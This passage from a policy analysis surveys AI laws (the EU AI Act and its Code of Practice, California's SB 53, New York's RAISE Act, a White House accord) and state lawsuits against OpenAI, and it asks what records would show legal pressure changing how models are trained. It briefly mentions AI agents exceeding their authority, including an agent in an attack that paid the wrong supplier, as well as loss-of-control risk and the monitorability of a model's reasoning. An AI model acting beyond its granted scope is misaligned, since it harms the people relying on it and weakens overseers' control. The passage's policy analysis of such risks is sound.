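Anthropic is again a partial comparison, because it isn't a defendant in the states' suits either. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. This suggests a developer can slow down without being sued, though Anthropic had disclosed security incidents of its own and could also have feared lawsuits.

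Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. The evidence so far fits choice better than compulsion, though anticipated liability may have contributed.

### What the rules for developers require

Several laws apply to frontier developers directly, whoever their customers are.

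| Rule | Status | Main demand | Property, test or document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, adversarial tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Mostly documents and tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Risk thresholds that the developer sets, and evidence that it stays within them | Test and document |
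| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, reports on new models and on serious incidents | Document |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar frameworks and incident reports | Document |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Audits | Outside check |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Organisational procedure |

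None of these rules limits how often an agent may exceed its authority. The EU comes closest to requiring a property of the model, because developers of the most powerful models must reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Developers could meet that duty through training, but the Code treats changing a model's behaviour as one option alongside measures such as filters and restricted access. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

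The clearest result of these laws so far is a document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code. It defines severe harm to include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. An agent that pays the wrong supplier would fall far below these thresholds, as the Hugging Face attack apparently did. OpenAI describes its risk levels for loss of control as largely exploratory.

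SB 53 can make developers' promises enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI promises in its framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, so in principle the law could block a release. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

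The penalties differ a lot in size. At its current run rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover also applies to developers of general-purpose models, and would be about $390 million on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, carries no legal penalty. Auditors could add pressure, especially by testing models independently, but an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own procedures would mostly create more paperwork.

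### The request to bar self-improving models

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want courts to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). This restriction would be stronger than any of the rules above. Florida's attorney general has separately asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

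No ruling on the eight states' request has been reported. The allegations were still unproven in mid-October, and a month later the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) described the suits as continuing. In its own suit, California asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. The state relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are much older than SB 53.

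An order against self-improving models would restrict training directly, but a judge would need a way to decide whether a model is aligned. OpenAI offers a starting point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. A court could order OpenAI to show those documents to an outside expert. Such an order would still be a rule about evidence, but it could stop a training run if the evidence were weak.

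OpenAI objects to facing such limits alone. It told the Associated Press that California was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that in late November the company called for shared safety thresholds so that careful companies don't suffer commercially, and said its September pause had hurt it competitively. A rule for the whole industry could reduce the commercial disadvantage of training models more carefully, which a court order against one developer would not do.

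### What would count as proof

Three kinds of evidence would tie a change in training to the law.

- A training target that cites a legal duty. An example would be a maximum rate of scope violations that a developer adopted to meet the EU's risk-reduction duty and then used to decide when a training run could continue.
- A budget that grew because of legal exposure. As in the chatbot cases, planning records could show whether managers paid for more scope or honesty training only after legal advice.
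- A release decision that turned on a legal duty. For GPT-6.1, the useful record would be the review that set the standard it failed. If OpenAI had adopted the same standard before July, the attack and the investigations that followed cannot explain it.

California's lawsuit may be the best chance of seeing such records. The state's complaint says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, but the court could order the company to produce more.

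OpenAI has proposed that developers be required to show they can monitor a model well enough before it passes the first capability threshold. If a regulator made that a condition of release, and a developer then retrained or held back a model because its reasoning had become harder to monitor, that would be a public example of the law changing what a developer trains in order to preserve a property few ordinary customers would notice.
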